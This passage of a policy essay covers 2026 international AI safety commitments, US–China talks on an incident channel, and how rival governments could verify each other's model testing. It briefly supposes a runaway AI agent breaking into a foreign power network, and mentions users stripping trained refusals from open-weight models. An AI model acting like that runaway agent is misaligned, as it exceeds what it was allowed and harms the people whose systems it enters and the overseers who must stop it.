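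Only five of the nine governments had signed the September call. Britain is probably the most important addition, because it has UK AISI. But Germany, Australia and Singapore are not on the Dutch list. BetaKit reports that the American and Chinese governments did not join, nor did Google and Meta.

The developers that signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have a way of shutting down any model they control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise could help with runaway agents. The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers support testing only where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements, so a company could keep that promise without changing what it does now.

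The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format and to create a shared public collection of testing tools and results. They will strengthen existing arrangements for incident reports and consider whether a new mechanism would help. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

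There is little sign yet that anyone has carried out the common commitments. The closest thing to a practical step is the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, agreed three days later. The two countries commit to exploring closer work between UK AISI and AI Norway, including sharing good practice in testing. The statement doesn't promise Norway access to an unreleased model.

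### The talks between the United States and China

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), he kept chip controls out of the proposal, which made it easier for Beijing to consider.

Days later, at their Washington summit, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House version has "super intelligence" where China's has "AI".

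Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's runaway AI agent broke into a Chinese power network, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A prompt warning, with evidence that the company had stopped the agent, would give Chinese officials a reason to wait before responding.

But the two governments hadn't publicly defined "incident". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side. VOA reported that in mid-November the channel was not yet operating and the two sides relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

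Bessent had said he expected the next talks to include an exchange of good practice in testing models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Published accounts of the meeting don't report that the incident channel had opened or that the governments had agreed on a testing method.

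The most specific result was on military use. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. The understanding also wouldn't affect a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital.

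During the same visit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while Xi called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, they were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A definition of an incident and the names of the two offices would be better signs of progress there than another general promise.

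| Agreement | Who is in it | Main absentees | What is binding | What governments have carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September call | 21 countries and the European Commission by 22 September | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | Nothing | No institution or testing programme yet |
| Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | United States, China, Google, Meta | Promises, with no penalties | No common framework yet; Britain and Norway plan to share testing practice |
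| US–China talks | The two main supplier countries | Everyone else | Political agreements, one of them only spoken | Talks between leaders and senior officials; the channel was not operating in mid-November |

### What rivals could check without exchanging weights

Neither supplier country will give the other its model weights, but each could check a lot without them. Models on public sale are easy to test, because American testers can open accounts with Chinese developers, and Chinese testers with American ones, if the developers allow it. The governments could agree on a limit of a few thousand questions, which is enough for a test but far too few for distillation. Testers don't need an account for open-weight models.

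An unreleased model is harder to test. One country could write tasks and let the other run them in its own laboratory, but the host might use a weaker model to make its company look harmless. To make such a swap more difficult, the host could first hand over a cryptographic hash of the weights. Visiting inspectors would later watch a computer recalculate the hash from the stored file and rerun some of the tasks. They would leave with only the hash and the answers.

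A small sample can catch a good deal of cheating. If the host falsified 10% of the answers and the inspectors reran 20 at random, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one false answer. If it had falsified only 2%, the chance would drop to 33%.

The inspectors must also trust the computer, which the host could have rigged. The host won't accept one the inspectors bring, because it might copy the weights. Arms-control researchers face the same problem when designing equipment to check nuclear warheads. One proposal is for the two sides to build several identical machines together, use one chosen at random and let the inspectors take another apart.

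Governments could also declare their largest training runs and let the other side compare the declaration with a data centre's size and power use. Suppose a centre has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they do 4 × 10^19 a second, so a run of 10^26 operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. An inspector who visited twice a year could miss the whole run. Continuous power readings would show that the centre was busy, but not whether it was training a new model or serving customers.

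Incident reports are easier to verify because the victim has its own records. If China found an American agent in one of its networks and received no notice from Washington, it would know that the channel had failed or that the developer hadn't noticed the agent.

No method on this list would reveal a model that a spy agency keeps on a hidden computer. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions would be even harder to check, because it concerns what happens inside a command post. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

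### Objections to joint testing

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, called the September appeal too slow. He argued that a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on, and that the EU and the US could already enforce existing laws, including those against hacking (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He is probably right that a treaty would take years. But five institutes can sign a testing contract without a treaty, and the contract would not stop governments from enforcing their laws in the meantime.

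A joint test can also delay a launch. A deadline helps by letting the developer go ahead on day 30 if the institutes haven't finished. The 30 days should start only when the institutes have a working model, because otherwise a developer could use up the time by delivering a broken one.

Critics also fear that governments will settle on the weakest standard they can all accept. The cautious wording on outside testing in the Paris Call suggests this happens. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that countries could supervise models in different ways. The danger is greatest under mutual recognition, because a developer could take its model to the most lenient institute and use that result everywhere. A shared minimum test, which any country may add to, largely avoids this. The two-vote rule also helps, because one lenient government can't block a delay.

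Sharing tests with more governments makes a leak more likely. Secret tasks may reveal which techniques a country's spies know, and a list of unrepaired flaws would be even more useful to an enemy. The institutes can reduce the risk by exchanging scores and hashes instead of the tasks, and by telling only the maintainers about a flaw. Allies that already protect technology together, such as the signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, could share more with one another than they would with China. The remaining risk will still be too high for a few tasks based on secret intelligence.

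Testing may also favour large companies. If preparing for a joint test costs $2 million, it would take up 0.2% of a $1 billion development budget but 10% of a $20 million one. Exempting models that score well below the threshold on a cheap first test would spare most small developers. Governments could pay for the remaining tests, which would also make the testers less dependent on the companies. Large developers would still have some advantage, because they already have staff who deal with the institutes.

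The most serious objection is that the system misses open-weight models from developers outside the agreement. If a Chinese company publishes its weights without warning, the institutes have no chance to test the model or delay its release. The Paris signatories acknowledge a related danger, that users can strip the trained refusals out of an open model, but they don't say how to address it.

The institutes can test such a model on the day it appears and tell defenders what it can do. They can also use their tests of closed models as an early warning. If open models stay about four months behind and a closed model crosses the threshold in January, every government can expect a downloadable equivalent in about May and set its patching deadlines for April.
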